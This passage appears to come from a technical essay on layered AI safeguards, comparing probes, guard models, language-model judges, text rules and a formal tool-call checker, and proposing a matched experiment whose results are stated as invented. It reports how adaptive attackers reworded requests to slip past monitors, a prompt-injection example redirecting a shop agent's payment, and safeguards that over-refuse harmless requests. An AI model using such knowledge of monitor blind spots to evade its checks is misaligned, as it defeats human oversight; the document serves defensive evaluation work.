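The researchers then gave every safeguard the same 800 requests, taken from the final results of all their searches. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked a single request, so both had the same record as the unprotected model. Including the unprotected model in the comparison helps distinguish this case from one in which two working safeguards have identical blind spots.

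A safeguard can also block many requests and still add almost no protection. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 requests, but nearly all of those it blocked would have failed anyway. The probe's failures had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports this as a general pattern. Models and monitors both tend to treat explicit wording as a sign of harm, so a monitor flags the openly harmful requests that the model would refuse anyway. The paper recommends reporting a monitor's recall on the harmful requests that the model would answer. Its analysis of activations covers only one protected model, but the recommendation doesn't depend on the cause of the overlap.

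Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and answers the other 100. A monitor catches 870 of the refused requests and 30 of the answered ones. The monitor has a recall of 90 per cent on a standard benchmark, but it stops only 30 per cent of the model's errors.

The middle-layer probe on Vicuna had badly misleading results on an ordinary test. It had an AUC of 0.93 for separating the benchmark's harmful requests from its harmless ones, and it blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests in their original wording. It blocked none of the 300 reworded requests that the adaptive attacker produced, because the new wording moved their scores into the range for harmless requests. The threshold also didn't transfer to new data. The researchers had set it to block 1 per cent of general instructions, but it blocked 26 per cent of the benchmark's harmless requests.

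### What got past the assembled system

An operator who has tested each safeguard separately might estimate the whole system's breach rate by counting the behaviours that got past every safeguard. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, this estimate was 47 per cent, but 57 per cent of attacks succeeded when the adaptive attacker targeted all six together. The altered-copy vote, the strongest of the six, let through 65 per cent by itself. Adding the other five therefore lowered the breach rate by about 7 percentage points, instead of the 17 expected from the separate tests.

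Similarly, four pairs of safeguards each let through more attacks when combined than the separate tests predicted, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone. With all seven safeguards in place, too few attacks succeeded to determine whether the other six improved on the guard model alone.

The estimate for harmless requests was also too optimistic. Tested separately, the safeguards refused 60 of the 100 harmless requests between them. The complete system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change what the model receives, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests, the system refused 398.

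Even the guard model's result depended on the attacker. Another adaptive attacker, which used a different method and tried about a thirtieth as many requests, succeeded against the guard 19 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the original attacker. It did much worse than the original attacker against every other safeguard. Testing with only the original attacker would have given the operator far too much confidence in the best safeguard.

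### Text rules and language-model judges

The safeguards around Vicuna mostly depended on the model they protected. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) compared five checks whose methods differ more clearly. Each check judges an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database or publishing a password, before the agent carries them out. One check is a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of the action. The other four are general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges.

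Yang tested all five on the same 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which they should have blocked. The rules missed 13.4 per cent of the dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, they would both miss 1.4 per cent of the dangerous actions, and they both missed 1.3 per cent. Two judges that each missed 10.5 per cent would both miss 1.1 per cent if their errors were independent, but they both missed 5.2 per cent.

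The paper expresses this as the number of independent checks that would give the same joint miss rate:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, the square root of their product for two checks. For the two judges, n = ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or about 1.3. The second judge was worth about a third of an independent check. For the rules and the judge, n is about 2.1, slightly more than two independent checks would give, though with only seven joint misses the difference is well within chance.

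These figures count a request for human review as a catch. If such a request counts as a miss, the median correlation is 0.43 between judges and 0.014 between the rules and a judge. One judge asked for review on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, and five of the study's conclusions depend on how these requests are counted. A developer testing a system like CORA, which can ask the user to confirm an action, has to make the same choice, and a confirmation request is a good outcome only if users tend to notice the danger.

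Choosing a judge from another company made little difference. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek and tested it on two of the three collections of actions. Under the stricter count, pairs that included the DeepSeek judge were worth between 1.26 and 1.34 independent checks, compared with between 1.22 and 1.32 for pairs from a single company.

Rules can be independent of a judge and still be poor safeguards. The rules missed 52.9 per cent of the dangerous actions in a collection about cloud services and other areas they weren't written for. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the rules' overall misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

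The near-zero correlation does not establish that the rules and the judges fail independently, because the study had too few joint misses. On dangerous commands collected by another team, their errors overlapped considerably. The study also did not include an adaptive attacker, who could learn the patterns and write commands that avoid them.

### Checking actions against formal rules

Text patterns are a crude kind of rule. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a checker that applies formal rules to an agent's tool calls, the commands with which it changes orders, makes payments or looks up records. They wrote the rules in Lean 4, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. LeanGuard allows a call only if

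(some permission covers it) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no part of the check fails with an error).

Suppose a shop's agent is exchanging an item, and its data contains a hidden instruction to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card. If the agent proposes the charge, LeanGuard denies it because the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange and the card isn't on the customer's account. LeanGuard gets these facts from the shop's database and a protected record of earlier events, so a false claim of customer approval in the instruction doesn't affect its decision.

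Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on customer-service tasks, with and without LeanGuard, a checker that runs only the calls that satisfy a set of rules. Without LeanGuard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbid. With it they carried out none, as must happen if LeanGuard works as designed. This result doesn't show that the rules cover every harmful action. When LeanGuard also explained its refusals, the agents completed 70.9 per cent of tasks, compared with 72.7 per cent without LeanGuard, a difference that could be due to chance.

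On a benchmark of attacks against agents, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent. The success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent, because the agents were allowed to read records but not change them. In telecoms, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes, the success rate on those tasks stayed at about 75 per cent, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent.

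LeanGuard can't block harm in what the agent writes to the user, such as a false diagnosis or a misreported bill. Attacks that required only a harmful reply still succeeded 30.2 per cent of the time, down from 41.0 per cent. In all 289 attacks that succeeded despite LeanGuard, it had allowed no call that changed anything.

Language models can also affect the decision indirectly. The researchers used one to draft the rules, which people then corrected, and another to simulate the customer's confirmation, which was sometimes wrong. If a developer used the policy model or a closely related one for either job, that model's mistakes could get into the checker, even though the checker itself makes no judgements.

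### Is the base the right thing to change?

An operator who wants two components to fail on different inputs can change the guard's base model, the information it receives or how it reaches a decision. Yang's results support changing how it decides, since text rules differed from the judges far more than judges from different companies did from one another. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, ran a pre-registered test of twelve small prompted monitors under attack. The test found that sharing a source of evidence predicted which payment monitors failed together (a rank correlation of 0.698), while sharing a model family did not (0.010).

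A robot experiment suggests that separate weights aren't enough either. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) compares a safety monitor with a simpler approach, which trains one robot policy five times with different random seeds and treats disagreement among the five versions as a warning. The versions tended to choose the same wrong action, so their disagreement identified failures with an AUC of 0.525, barely better than guessing. This is an extreme case because the policies had the same design and learned the same task, but it shows how similar the errors of separately trained networks can be.

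Building the guard from a different base model can help with only some failures. A guard with a different image encoder might detect a small warning sign that the policy model's encoder loses, but it can't reliably detect a convincing forgery of a whole screenshot without other evidence.

These studies leave the original question open. The judges and payment monitors were prompted models rather than classifiers fine-tuned for safety, and the researchers didn't test whether a monitor is worse at catching errors by a policy model from its own base. In the Holo1 test, a model did check its own work, but the checkers being compared differed in ability as well as base.

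A limited search found no published experiment that tests matched safety classifiers on a policy model's errors, with one classifier trained from the same base model as the policy model and the other from a different base model.

### A matched test of the base

A developer could run that experiment on a phone agent. The agent's base is called P here, and all the results below are invented.

The developer first chooses another base, Q, that is similar to P in parameter count and general ability but has a different image encoder and no known teacher in common with it. The developer then fine-tunes one guard from each base on the same labelled examples, with the same method and equal effort spent choosing the settings. The labels should come from people or from a model unrelated to both bases. The developer sets each guard's threshold so that it blocks 5 per cent of harmless actions in a separate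 test.

Next, the developer gives the agent 4,000 tasks that each contain a danger, such as a fake alert. The agent proposes a harmful action in 400 of them. For comparison, the developer collects 400 harmful actions from an agent built on a third, unrelated base model. People judge which actions are harmful without knowing which agent proposed them.

The agent's errors may be harder to detect than the comparison agent's. To measure this, the developer runs five other classifiers, none related to P or Q, and calls an action hard if at least three of them miss it. Suppose 300 of the agent's 400 errors are hard, but only 100 of the comparison agent's are.

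| Harmful actions | Missed by the guard on P (the agent's base) | Missed by the guard on Q |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison agent, easy (300) | 24 (8%) | 24 (8%) |
| Comparison agent, hard (100) | 44 (44%) | 44 (44%) |
| Comparison agent, all (400) | 68 (17%) | 68 (17%) |
| Phone agent, easy (100) | 12 (12%) | 8 (8%) |
| Phone agent, hard (300) | 168 (56%) | 144 (48%) |
| Phone agent, all (400) | 180 (45%) | 152 (38%) |

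The guard on P misses 17 per cent of the comparison agent's errors and 45 per cent of the phone agent's. It would be wrong to blame the shared base for all 28 percentage points. A guard that misses 8 per cent of easy cases and 44 per cent of hard ones should miss

0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 44 = 35 per cent

of the phone agent's errors, simply because more of them are hard. Difficulty therefore accounts for 18 of the 28 points. The guard on Q misses 38 per cent, 3 points more than expected, although it doesn't share the agent's base. Perhaps the split into easy and hard is too coarse, or perhaps P and Q learned some of the same mistakes from similar data. The remaining 7 points are the estimated effect of sharing a base.

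Chance could account for part of those 7 points. Both guards judged the same 400 errors, so the uncertainty depends on how often they disagreed. Suppose the guard on P missed 60 errors that the guard on Q caught, and the guard on Q missed 32 that the guard on P caught. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference then runs from about 2 to 12 points. With only 50 errors and the same rates of disagreement, it would run from about −6 to 20.

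The interval doesn't include differences between training runs, so the developer should train each guard several times with different seeds. The estimate of difficulty also depends on the classifiers used to make it. In Yang's study, difficulty explained between 31.8 and 61.8 per cent of the judges' excess joint misses, depending partly on which other checks supplied the estimate. Repeating the analysis with another set of classifiers would show how much this choice affects the result. The direct comparison of the two guards is less sensitive to the choice because both guards judge the same errors.

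Swapping the roles gives a stronger check. The developer builds a second agent on Q, with the same training as the first, and tests both guards on the new agent's errors. If a shared base causes the extra misses, the guard on Q should now miss more errors than the guard on P. If the guard on P misses more again, it is probably just weaker on the kinds of errors phone agents make.

The results so far cover only a fixed set of actions. The agent and the guard fail together on 4.5 per cent of the 4,000 dangerous tasks when the guard is on P, and on 3.8 per cent when it is on Q. In the complete system, the agent can try again after a refusal, and its next proposal may be harmful in a way that the guard misses. The developer therefore has to test the whole system, on harmless tasks as well as dangerous ones, and against an adaptive attacker.

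| Assembled system (invented results) | Guard on P | Guard on Q |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tasks that end in harm | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Successful attacks by an adaptive attacker (300 attempts each) | 24% | 22% |
| Harmless tasks that fail | 12% | 15% |

The two attack rates are too close to tell apart with 300 attempts against each system. The guard on Q prevents slightly more harm on the fixed tasks, but the agent fails more often on harmless tasks with that guard, even though both guards block the same share of harmless actions when tested alone. Perhaps the guard on Q tends to block steps for which the agent can't find an alternative.

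If one task in 1,000 contains a danger, switching from P to Q would prevent about five harmful outcomes per million tasks and cause about 30,000 more harmless tasks to fail. For an agent that mostly books flights, the developer might keep the guard on P, even though that guard's errors overlap more with the agent's. For an agent that can empty a bank account, preventing five harmful outcomes might justify the extra failures, although a fixed limit on payments could prevent the same losses with fewer failed tasks.
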